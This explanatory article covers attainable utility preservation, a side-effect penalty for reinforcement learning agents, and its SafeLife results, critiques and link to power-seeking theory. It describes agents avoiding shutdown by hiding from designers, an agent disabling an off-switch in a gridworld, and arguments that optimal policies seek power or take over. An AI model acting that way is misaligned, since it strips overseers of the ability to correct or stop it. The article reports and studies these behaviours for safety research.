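# Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife and Alex Turner's turn away from impact measures

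## How the penalty works and how it was fitted to SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a reinforcement learning method for training an AI agent to do its task without causing damage along the way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets the reward for each situation or action. AUP subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its own. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published the method in 2019 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a large and chaotic grid game, where it reduced side effects on all four tasks, though by widely varying amounts. By 2022, Turner was calling the method pointless for aligning artificial general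 intelligence, or making AI with the full range of human abilities do what people want.

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its designers did not want. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. The designers could add a penalty for it, but then they would need others for knocking over the lamp and scuffing the floor. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) write in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a designer has to specify both what to do and what not to do. The list of what not to do never ends. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, treat this as a version of the frame problem, an old puzzle in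 AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. Gaps in the list matter because an agent that maximises reward puts no value on anything the reward function omits, so it will smash a vase to save one step.

Language-model agents that work on people's computers now have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses user reports in which overwriting accounts for 44% of the harmful file operations and deletion for 39%. Some agents wiped entire drives. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a benchmark of 201 tasks to measure "collateral damage" from harmless requests. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern back to the earlier work on reinforcement learning and says that researchers have mostly considered it when evaluating language-model agents. AUP acts earlier, by changing the reward the agent learns from.

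AUP is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action matters so that designers can penalise large effects without listing them. The simplest impact measure compares the world with its starting state and subtracts a penalty for each object that has changed. Changes of the same size get the same penalty, so pushing a box one square across an open floor counts as much as pushing it one square into a corner, where nobody can get it out again.

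AUP measures what the agent could still achieve. While a box is on the open floor, almost any goal that involves it remains about as reachable as before, but once the box is in a corner, most of those goals are out of reach. The goal the designers intended may well be one of them. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagine a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can quickly correct the reward function, but the equipment stays broken. The researchers argue that if the robot had kept its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it would probably have kept its ability to pursue the right one too, even without being told what it was.

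### The formula

Attainable utility is the most discounted future reward an agent could collect from a given state under a given reward function. "Discounted" means that reward counts for less the later it comes: with a discount of 0.97, each step of delay takes off 3%. A Q-value is the discounted future reward to expect from taking a particular action now and acting well afterwards. With these two ideas in hand, the reward that an AUP agent learns from is

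R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / |ℛ|) Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op) |

- s is the current state and a is the action under consideration.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward.
- ℛ is a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to compute the penalty, and |ℛ| is how many there are.
- Q_i(s, a) is the Q-value of action a under the i-th auxiliary reward function.
- The no-op is the action of doing nothing, and Q_i(s, no-op) is its Q-value.
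- λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. At zero the agent cares only about the task.

The penalty uses absolute values, so it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Few designers would object to an agent that became better at the right goal, but Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent can also gain ability by avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off to correct it, hiding from them would let it do far more than waiting would, which raises its Q-values for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

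Proposition 1 in the SafeLife paper shows how the formula separates what the agent can undo from what it cannot. Suppose that auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that moves are deterministic. Suppose also that acting leads to one state, waiting leads to another, and the agent can get from either to the other in k steps. Then, for any auxiliary reward function, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. This holds because the agent can always move from the worse state to the better one. At worst, it earns nothing on the way and then collects everything available from the better state k steps late, so it loses no more than k steps of full reward.

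For k = 2 and γ = 0.97, the maximum gap is 1 + 0.97 = 1.97. The Q-values at the moment of choice are one step earlier, which multiplies the gap by another 0.97. If there is no way back, the maximum gap rises to 1 / (1 − γ), the value of receiving full reward forever.

| States reached by acting and by waiting | Largest gap in attainable utility | Largest gap in Q-values | Largest penalty at λ = 0.1 |
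|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps apart in both directions | 1.97 | about 1.9 | 0.19 |
| No way back | 33.3 | about 32 | 3.2 |

These figures are upper bounds, so an action that the agent can reverse in two steps will receive only a small penalty under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for an irreversible action might be as high as 3.2 or might be zero, depending on whether the auxiliary rewards involve whatever the action destroyed. SafeLife uses a single auxiliary reward, so the penalty depends heavily on what that reward involves.

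### Doing nothing as the baseline

Every impact measure needs a baseline to compare the agent's action with. The starting state is the easiest choice, but the world changes by itself, so the agent would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues found that this baseline gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot keeps being penalized for the difference until it puts the vase back on the belt.

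At each step, AUP therefore compares what happens from the present state if the agent acts with what happens if it does nothing now. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe. The rule never penalizes inaction, which is most of its appeal and also a weakness. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car might judge that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

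In a sharper example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a house must open the door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing, which by then includes the vase breaking. Closing the door would save the vase and preserve the agent's ability to pursue any goal that involves vases, which counts as a change from the baseline. The agent is therefore penalized for closing the door but not for walking away.

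They recommend running the do-nothing comparison from the beginning of the episode, so that the baseline still has the vase intact. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it also brings back the problem of the robot returning its rescued vase to the belt. To fix this, they suggest a task reward that the agent keeps receiving for as long as the vase is safe. The designer must then specify which effects belong to the task, which is at least easier than listing all those that don't.

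In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Daniel Filan raised the door example with Turner and suggested two possible fixes. The agent might distinguish people, whose reactions it should leave alone, from forces such as the wind. Or it might distinguish the intended effects of its task from the effects of steps along the way, and undo only the latter. Turner could imagine either one working for practical purposes, but thought that neither felt like "just cutting it away cleanly", and expected both to get messy and fail in edge cases. Turner added that some versions of AUP calculate the penalty as if the agent will act once and then do nothing for a while, in order to catch delayed effects. Such an agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it intends to close it, and is penalized again for closing it.

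### From small gridworlds to SafeLife

The first tests, in 2019, used five gridworlds, tiny checkerboard worlds in which an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Each had one side effect to avoid: shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary reward functions by default, each assigning a random number to every state, and found that about five were enough. An AUP agent that looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world got the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An AUP agent without a model got the best outcome in four and disabled the off-switch in the other.

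That failure comes from comparing actions over a single step. In the off-switch world, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and the discount of 0.996 used in these tests, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing now has a Q-value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1, when the real stake is 250. The SafeLife version of AUP makes the same single-step comparison and has no model for looking ahead.

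Behaving well is much harder in SafeLife. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI, built it on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together by fixed rules. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three, and every other cell stays as it is. Small disturbances can spread a long way under these rules. SafeLife adds walls, crates that the agent can push, trees that never die, and "spawners" that create new living cells at random. The agent can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. The eight cells around the agent freeze, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

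The agent's task is either to create living cells in marked blue areas or to remove red ones. In version 1.0 of the game, removing a red cell earns one point and filling a blue square earns three. The green patterns around and between these targets don't affect the agent's reward, and many are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them permanently. Turner writes in a blog post on the experiment that most trained agents "plow through" them. The worst-case penalties in the table seem well proportioned to the points the agent can earn, since 0.19 is small and 3.2 is slightly more than the reward for filling a blue square. This comparison is rough because the published training procedure doesn't keep the actual auxiliary reward between 0 and 1.

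The side effect score compares the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode with the one they would have reached in the same time without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, so nudging a pattern raises the score less than destroying it does. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use this score only for testing. They would consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty that singles out green cells, because the point is to find out whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody has described to it.

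### Training in three stages

The random auxiliary rewards used in 2019 could not scale to SafeLife. When a reward function gives each state its own random number, the agent cannot predict one state's reward from another's, so it has to visit every state many times before its Q-values are useful. That is feasible with a few dozen states, but SafeLife has billions. Turner and colleagues needed an auxiliary reward that required no knowledge of the task but had enough structure for a neural network to learn.

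The researchers made the auxiliary reward function by compressing images of the screen. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random, dividing its time equally among the levels it will train on (eight in the main experiment), and stores what it sees. The researchers shrink these images, reduce them to brightness values and use them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Theirs uses only one number. The encoder, the half of the network that compresses the image, then becomes the auxiliary reward function, and the higher the number it gives a screen, the higher the reward. Nobody chose what the number stands for, but similar screens tend to get similar numbers, and a network can learn from that.

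Over the next 1 million steps, a second network learns the Q-values for this reward. In effect, the agent practises a meaningless goal to learn how well it could achieve it from different positions. With only one auxiliary reward, the sum in the formula has a single term, the difference in Q-value between acting and waiting.

The second network then stays fixed while a new agent spends 3.9 million steps learning the task, with the penalty subtracted from its reward at every step. The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over this stage λ rises linearly from 0.001 to 0.1. An agent that faces the full penalty before it has learned to earn points soon learns that standing still is its best option. Starting with λ near zero lets the agent learn the task first and then find less destructive ways of doing it. On level types with more green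 cells, the agent trained for an extra million steps. On those with spawners, it trained for 2 million steps on easier levels, then 1.9 million on the real ones.

The discount factor was 0.97 throughout, the value Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen for SafeLife. An agent in this game loses the points it has earned if its patterns collapse, and they found that a discount factor closer to 1 blurred early gains with later losses and made learning difficult. AUP applies the same discount to the auxiliary Q-values. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for less than 5% of its full value, so the penalty barely reflects damage to anything the agent could use only that far ahead.

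## What the SafeLife experiment showed and where it fell short

Until 2020, researchers had demonstrated side effect penalties only in tiny worlds, where an agent could learn a separate value for every state. In a blog post about the SafeLife results, Turner recalls that some people expected AUP to become impractical in anything larger. On all four SafeLife tasks, an AUP agent with a single automatically generated auxiliary reward caused fewer side effects than an agent with no penalty, and on the noisiest task it also earned more reward. Turner had expected the method to scale up, but thought it would take more engineering than it did.

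### Results on the four tasks

The name of each task describes its levels. On "append" levels the agent creates living cells in the blue areas, and on "prune" levels it removes red ones. "Still" levels have no spawners, and "easy" levels have fewer green cells to damage. The four tasks were append-still-easy, prune-still-easy, append-still and append-spawn, where spawners keep adding yellow cells at random. Turner and colleagues trained agents under five conditions:

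- PPO: the task reward alone.
- DQN: the task reward alone, with deep Q-networks, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
- AUP: the task reward minus the AUP penalty.
- AUP with a random projection: the same penalty, but with an auxiliary reward that weights the pixels of the shrunken screen image at random, without an autoencoder.
- Naive: the task reward minus a penalty for every cell that differs from the level's starting state.

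For each task, the researchers usually generated four curricula of eight random levels each and trained every condition with at least three random seeds per curriculum. AUP's total training steps included the 1.1 million used to prepare the penalty, so the AUP agent had less practice at the task itself than the PPO agent.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO |
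|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher |
| Prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Append-still | 63% | Lower |
| Append-spawn | 39% | 111% |

Append-spawn gives the best evidence for AUP, because it is the only one of the four tasks in which the world keeps changing by itself. The naive agent usually wandered and earned nothing there, and the random projection failed too. Weights & Biases, a company whose software tracks machine learning experiments, explains on its SafeLife benchmark page that penalizing all change works badly in such levels because the random changes can obscure the ones the agent causes. The agent may also destroy the spawners to reduce the random changes, which is a side effect caused by the penalty itself.

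But AUP also differs from the naive penalty in its baseline, which is doing nothing. A penalty on change with the same baseline might have worked better with the spawners. None of the five conditions tested this, so it is unclear how much of AUP's advantage came from measuring ability.

The naive penalty compared better with AUP on still levels, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Penalizing every change there is close to penalizing the side effect score directly. On prune-still-easy, the naive agent caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. Turner was puzzled that AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which seems simpler, and he did not resolve the question.

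AUP's result on append-still is harder to count as a success. The agent caused 63% as many side effects as PPO, but it earned less reward and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect side effect score, so a drop in side effects is weaker evidence of success when reward drops too. In his 2022 dissertation, Turner writes that AUP scales to complex environments "without sacrificing performance on the intended task", which overlooks the lower reward on append-still.

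### Varying the settings

The researchers also tried different settings on append-still-easy. With its default settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 27.8% on the same task in the main experiment. The researchers averaged the two sets of results differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the 27.8% figure.

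AUP's advantage over PPO held across many settings. The researchers trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode, and used autoencoders that compressed the screen into 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but for each number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

AUP was more sensitive to the penalty weight λ. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A designer would notice that at once, but a weight that is too low is harder to spot, because the agent does its task normally while causing damage that nobody has specified or measured. SafeLife's side effect score lets researchers check for this damage, but AUP is meant for situations where no such score exists. One of the paper's reviewers raised a related problem, asking how the researchers had chosen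 their settings and would decide when to stop training.

### Why one auxiliary reward was enough

Nobody has explained why a single auxiliary reward worked so well in SafeLife. AUP needed about five or more auxiliary rewards to avoid side effects reliably in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife it did worse with four or eight than with one.

Turner and colleagues guess that the values of different goals rise and fall together. Destroying a pattern may leave an agent unable to achieve many different goals, so the loss would lower the value of almost any goal. One goal could then stand in for the rest, which would make extra goals redundant. The researchers didn't test this guess, and it doesn't make clear why extra goals would do harm.

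The researchers built each auxiliary reward from the autoencoder's output, which is a single number by default. If the test with several rewards kept that default, the rewards would have been copies of one another, differing at most in scale, whereas the gridworld tests used random, independent rewards. More copies of one reward would not give the agent a wider range of abilities to preserve, so the SafeLife result may be weak evidence about whether variety helps.

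It is also unclear why one number was enough to describe the screen. Turner had expected more numbers to make the auxiliary reward easier to learn, but they tended to make side effects worse. The researchers' data suggest that the agent learned the more complicated rewards poorly, which would make the penalty less accurate. A reviewer objected that this makes it impossible to tell whether more complicated rewards are worse in themselves or only harder to learn.

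On append-still-easy, AUP overtook PPO in reward even though it started learning the task 1.1 million steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour while it learns. Designers normally need to understand the task to write a useful shaping reward, so it would be surprising if a randomly generated one helped. This idea is also untested, and AUP's lower reward on append-still counts against it as a general explanation.

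### What changed between the draft and the final paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for a spotlight presentation and published five reviews of the submitted draft. The reviewers disagreed about how new the work was. One called it "ground-breaking" because no earlier side effect penalty had worked in such a complicated setting without reducing reward. Another wrote that the researchers had applied an existing technique to an existing environment, and a third complained of "little to no modification". According to the meta-review, all of them agreed after discussion that the experimental results were significant and novel.

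Both sides were partly right. The formula was the same as in 2019, but the automatically generated auxiliary reward and the evidence that it worked were new. Even the most enthusiastic reviewer thought the paper was only a "proof of concept" that AUP can scale, not a thorough comparison with its competitors. That is still the best reading of the final version, partly because several results had weakened by then. The June 2020 draft used three trials per task, each with one random set of eight levels.

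| Result | Draft | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy: AUP's side effects relative to PPO | Under 5% | 27.8% |
| Append-still: length of AUP's episodes | About half of PPO's | About 780 steps, against 472 for PPO |
| Append-spawn: AUP's reward relative to PPO | 131% | 111% |
| Append-spawn: AUP's side effects relative to PPO | 46% | 39% |
| Settings test: AUP's default settings relative to PPO | 117% of the reward, no side effects | 98% of the reward, just over half the side effects |

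On append-still, the draft found that AUP had learned "effective and decisive policies" that finished levels in half the time PPO took, and the researchers suggested that AUP's small penalty for movement might be the reason. In the final paper, AUP was slower than PPO. One reviewer had called the draft's settings test "very suspicious" because the default settings gave a side effect score of about zero in that test but a visibly higher one in the main experiment. The size of the changes between versions shows that three trials could establish little, and the final figures are more reliable because they come from more levels and more runs.

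The same enthusiastic reviewer had also asked for a second learning algorithm and more auxiliary rewards. The final paper added a DQN condition and a test with several auxiliary rewards, but it used DQN only for another agent without a penalty, so it still tested AUP with just one learning algorithm. Most reviewers found the theory section unclear or unhelpful, and the researchers cut it back.

Reviewers made other requests that the final paper didn't meet. They wanted AUP compared with relative reachability, an impact measure that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, and with methods that train an agent under explicit safety constraints. They also suggested using the task reward as the auxiliary reward, which would have shown whether a meaningless goal works as well as a relevant one. The final paper compares AUP with only one other penalty, the naive one. The experiment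 therefore supports using AUP over no penalty, but it doesn't show how AUP compares with other serious methods for avoiding side effects.

### What the test left out

The researchers scored the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Over millions of steps, an agent and the network that estimates its penalty can both adapt to eight particular levels, but avoiding damage on an unfamiliar level is harder. In the settings test, where every episode took place on a new level, some AUP settings still greatly reduced side effects without losing reward. This is some evidence that AUP can work on unfamiliar levels, but the test covered only append-still-easy, one of the simpler tasks.

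Results also varied widely between curricula. In the blog post, Turner asked how often AUP does worse because of the levels it happens to get, and had no answer. A reviewer noted that the ranges of results for different conditions often overlapped, and asked what 46% of PPO's side effects would mean in a more realistic setting. This can't be determined from SafeLife, because its score counts all green patterns equally. Outside the game, an agent that broke half as many things might still break the most important one.

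AUP doesn't prevent damage during training either. The agent faces no penalty while it explores at random and practises its auxiliary goal, and almost none when it starts on the task. This is harmless in a simulation, but a robot that learned in a real factory could cause damage long before the penalty took effect. One reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in realistic environments, and pointed out that some may have no obvious way of doing nothing (a no-op), which AUP needs to compute its penalty.

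Computing time was a smaller problem. On a single graphics card, a trial took 8 hours with AUP, a third longer than the 6 hours with PPO. That increase is modest for one auxiliary reward, but under the published procedure each additional reward would need its own million steps of training.

### Later work in SafeLife

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright soon tested a different method in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), using 100 levels that were not in the training set. They trained a separate "safe agent" whose only goal was to avoid side effects. As the main agent learned its task, it was penalized for choosing actions that the safe agent would be unlikely to choose. A safe agent trained on one task could guide agents on another without more training, and the results were competitive with those of an agent penalized directly for side effects.

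On prune levels with spawners, the directly penalized agent caused little damage but failed at the task, while the SARL agents learned it. However, SARL needs someone to supply a measure of side effects for the safe agent to learn from, and AUP does not. Miret and colleagues describe their method as complementary to AUP and did not compare the two.

In October 2020, the Partnership on AI opened a public leaderboard for SafeLife, where people can also play the test levels. The partnership's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* reports that AI agents could not "come close" to human standards of safety there. In Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, a standard agent trained for 6 million steps earned about 30% of the available reward on append levels and took around 800 steps per level. The leaderboard's formula gives that performance 27.5 points before subtracting for side effects,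 and disturbing 14% of the patterns would push the score below zero. A good human score is in the low to mid 90s. The page lists AUP among the ideas to try next.

Later work also raised the question of whether agents become safer simply by getting better at their task. For *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained PPO and DQN agents on append-still for 5, 10 or 30 million steps, without a side effect penalty. They tested each agent on 13,000 episodes and scored its side effects on a scale where destroying every green cell counts as 1. An agent acting at random scored 0.688, which shows how destructive the first stage of AUP's training could be outside a simulation. PPO's score fell from 0.324 after 5 million steps to 0.241 after 10 million, then stayed level. DQN earned much more reward with longer training, but its side effects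 rose slightly.

PPO's side effects were low in episodes where it earned almost none or nearly all of the reward, and highest in between, a pattern that the averages don't show. Burden and colleagues suspect that the agent only partly knows what to do in the middle cases. Greater skill may therefore also explain some of the safety improvement in AUP's best results, on append-still-easy and append-spawn, where it earned more reward than PPO and caused less damage. Skill can't explain the result on append-still, where AUP caused less damage but earned less reward.

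*How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022) bases a safety method on the link between competence and damage. It adds a confidence measure to an existing agent, which switches to a safer policy whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. In SafeLife and a simpler game about vases, agents with this method achieved better combinations of performance and safety than agents without it. Like the other later studies, the paper did not test AUP, so the evidence for AUP in SafeLife still comes from the 2020 experiment.

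## The case for impact research as a way to understand power

Between 2019 and 2021, Turner doubted that impact measures would ever restrain advanced AI. He kept working on them because the research helped him understand what makes an event matter to someone and why an AI might seek power.

### Objections in 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2019* (2019) lists $30,000 for Turner's doctoral research. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, writes in the report that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of AI alignment. He backed Turner for the way he worked, which included reviewing mathematics textbooks in public, starting on open problems before finishing the usual reading, and asking for criticism early. But Habryka would have recommended a smaller grant, or none, if trusted researchers hadn't been excited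 about the work on impact.

Turner then asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, to explain this pessimism. He pointed out that a pessimist might think impact measurement was too hard to solve, or that even a full solution wouldn't be much use.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the paper with the open-door example, doubted that an impact measure could ignore human values and still be useful. In the real world, a randomly chosen goal would mostly concern things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules. Preserving the ability to pursue such goals would do little to protect vases or people. Designers could make the agent unable to perceive air molecules, but if they limited its senses too much, it might also fail to notice a poisonous gas. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what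 people value, which should be easier than specifying everything they value. Krakovna also urged researchers to try impact measures on something larger than gridworlds, such as Atari games, and the SafeLife experiment was roughly that kind of test.

Daniel Filan, who would interview Turner two years later, had a related worry. Any computer that does important work gives off heat and changes what people do and when, so in time it changes the weather and which children are born. To disregard such effects, an impact measure would have to be based on a description of the world much like the one people use. Filan suspected that providing this description would take about as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, in which case designers could teach the values and skip the impact measure.

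Turner replied that AUP doesn't measure how much the physical world changes. He compared ruining the Earth with rotating a vast region of the universe that nobody can ever reach. The rotation might count as the larger impact under a measure based on physical states, but only ruining the Earth affects what anyone can do. He also expected random goals to work for powerful agents, because taking over the world would make an agent better at almost any goal, even a meaningless one. This argument about random goals is stronger for takeovers than for vases, since breaking a vase hardly affects an agent's ability to arrange air molecules.

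For everyday side effects, Turner gave a different answer in the 2021 AXRP interview. Filan asked whether auxiliary goals should concern the temperature and pressure of a gas or the position of every molecule in it. Turner said he would instead give the auxiliary goals the same format as the main task's reward, which would probably already divide the world into objects, and then pick a goal that the agent could learn from a reasonable amount of experience. Filan asked whether human values therefore enter AUP through the choice of variables, and Turner agreed that they do in ordinary uses. Choosing a format still takes far less information than listing everything that matters. SafeLife barely tests whether designers can choose a format well, because the game's creators had already divided its world into cells, crates and walls.

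Other critics doubted that a working impact measure would be useful. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner's research on power, expected a strict penalty to block most interesting plans, including the useful ones. He expected a penalty loose enough to allow interesting plans to allow catastrophic ones too. The SafeLife experiment doesn't settle this, because its agents did useful work under a penalty that reduced damage but had no catastrophic plans available to them. Abram Demski worried that an agent optimizing hard would find whatever harmful actions a slightly faulty measure failed to penalize. Wei Dai pointed out that if AUP prevented only catastrophes, people couldn't safely use the agent for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget.

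Paul Christiano, whose comments Turner quoted in his request, questioned whether an AI disaster would be the kind that impact measures are meant to prevent. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people could no longer steer it. In that scenario, nobody builds an AI to have a small impact and finds that it has a large one. He thought low impact would matter most if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and feared doing so by accident, a situation that seemed unlikely to him.

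### Why Turner carried on

By early 2020, Turner had accepted several of these objections. Near the end of a series of blog posts about impact, he wrote that he wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. Competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, and an impact penalty adds to the cost of training, especially if they start with a strict penalty and relax it until the agent does something useful. Turner also worried about what would happen if people could build powerful AI but not align it. Low-impact agents might keep the world safe for a while, but the first person to loosen the penalty too far, or to drop it, "ends the game". He repeated Christiano's point that limiting each agent's impact might not stop a gradual loss of control.

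Even a perfect penalty would limit what good agents could do. Turner noted that an agent would need power to stop someone else's dangerous AI, and a penalty on gaining power would hinder that too.

Turner defended the research for a different benefit. Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* separates the ways people hoped impact measures would help, without endorsing the research as especially tractable or important. Turner was most excited about what alignment researchers call deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. A standard example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but which students can now reason about because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts.

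Turner thought debates about power-seeking AI needed similar work. He considered two arguments from animal behaviour confused, since animals don't behave optimally and evolution favours a narrow range of goals. Some people dismissed the danger because chimpanzees don't try to take over the planet, and others took it for granted because intelligent animals gather resources and thrive. With precise definitions, people could ask what share of reward functions would make it optimal for an agent to take control.

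Turner saw the SafeLife result as another reason to continue impact research. Two years earlier, he would have thought it crazy that an agent could avoid side effects by preserving its ability to pursue one random goal. He reasoned that if this result was so surprising, researchers must be misunderstanding something about the environments in which these agents learn.

This defence survives most of the 2019 objections because it doesn't require anyone to use AUP, but the new concepts still have to fit the AI systems that people build.

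The series took Turner about 700 hours over nine months. At the end, he gave his credence in each of its main claims. Some of these claims are about an idealized AUP agent, which pursues its goal without gaining power, whether or not anyone can write down a formula for it.

| Claim | Turner's credence |
|---|---|
| People feel impacted when their ability to get what they want changes | 95% |
| Idealized AUP prevents catastrophe, assuming that misaligned goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking | 85% |
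| Powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% |
| Misaligned goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal, because they reward seeking power | 70% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effect problems for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, with agents less capable than people | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalize gains in the ability to achieve their own goal than gains in the ability to achieve other goals | 65% |
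| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |

Multiplying 70% by 85% gives about a 60% chance that misaligned goals are dangerous in the way Turner thought and that idealized AUP would prevent the danger. He was much less confident that anyone could turn the idea into a simple formula. His 65% forecast for real-world tasks went far beyond the evidence, which came from gridworlds and SafeLife.

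### From random goals to a definition of power

Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal explanation of why protecting random goals should protect anything people care about. His intuition was that an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and one that becomes faster can pursue most goals better. To find out more, he worked through what AUP would do in very small environments. He realized that the answer would also help explain instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying active and gaining resources.

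Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- V*(s) is the attainable utility of state s.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change that.
- E is the average over all the reward functions in the distribution.
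- (1 − γ) / γ converts the total future reward into an average per step, where γ is the discount.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a final state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, where the agent can choose between two other final states, B and C. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

At A, the agent collects R(A) on every step, so V*(A) is R(A) / (1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves γR(A) / (1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ gives R(A). The average of R(A) is 1/2, so the agent's power at A is 1/2. At the junction, the agent chooses the better of B and C, and the same calculation gives the larger of their two rewards. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the larger averages 2/3. The agent therefore has more power at the junction than at A.

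An agent with a discount close to 1 gets nearly all its reward from the final state. A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right path is best for two thirds of reward functions. With a discount near 0, only the next state's reward matters, and each path is best for half of reward functions.

The definition is closely related to the AUP penalty, which also depends on how well the agent could pursue other goals. If AUP used many auxiliary rewards drawn from this distribution, a small penalty would imply a small change in power, because the change in an average can't be larger than the average size of the individual changes.

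This doesn't explain why a single auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife. Suppose the agent at the junction destroys the route to C. Its power falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but half of all reward functions give more reward for B than for C, so the agent can still earn just as much under them. An AUP agent with one of those as its only auxiliary reward would receive no penalty for the damage. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues guessed that the values of different goals rise and fall together, and they still describe that as speculation.

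### What the theorems prove

The general proofs rely on swapping rewards between states, which Turner illustrated on AXRP with Pac-Man. Under some reward functions, the best outcome is for a ghost to catch the player on the first level. Swapping the reward for that outcome with the reward for dying on level 53 produces a reward function under which it is best to stay alive until then. The player can reach many more outcomes by surviving the first ghost, so survival is best under more reward functions than an early death is.

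Turner and colleagues prove two main kinds of result. One applies at any discount rate, when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones. Turner's example is phoning a friend before going shopping. The caller can ask for a lift or insult the friend and end the friendship. Anything the caller could do after the insult is also possible after the polite call, and so is getting a lift. For most reward functions, keeping the friend is therefore at least as good as insulting them. This theorem is hard to apply because the copy has to be exact.

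The other kind of result is easier to use. It concerns agents that maximize average reward per step, so only the states they end up in matter. Such agents tend to move towards the larger set of final states. If shutdown is one final state among many, it is the best one for only a small share of reward functions. For example, in a world with 11 states where the agent can stay in any state forever, and rewards are random and independent, each state is best for one reward function in 11.

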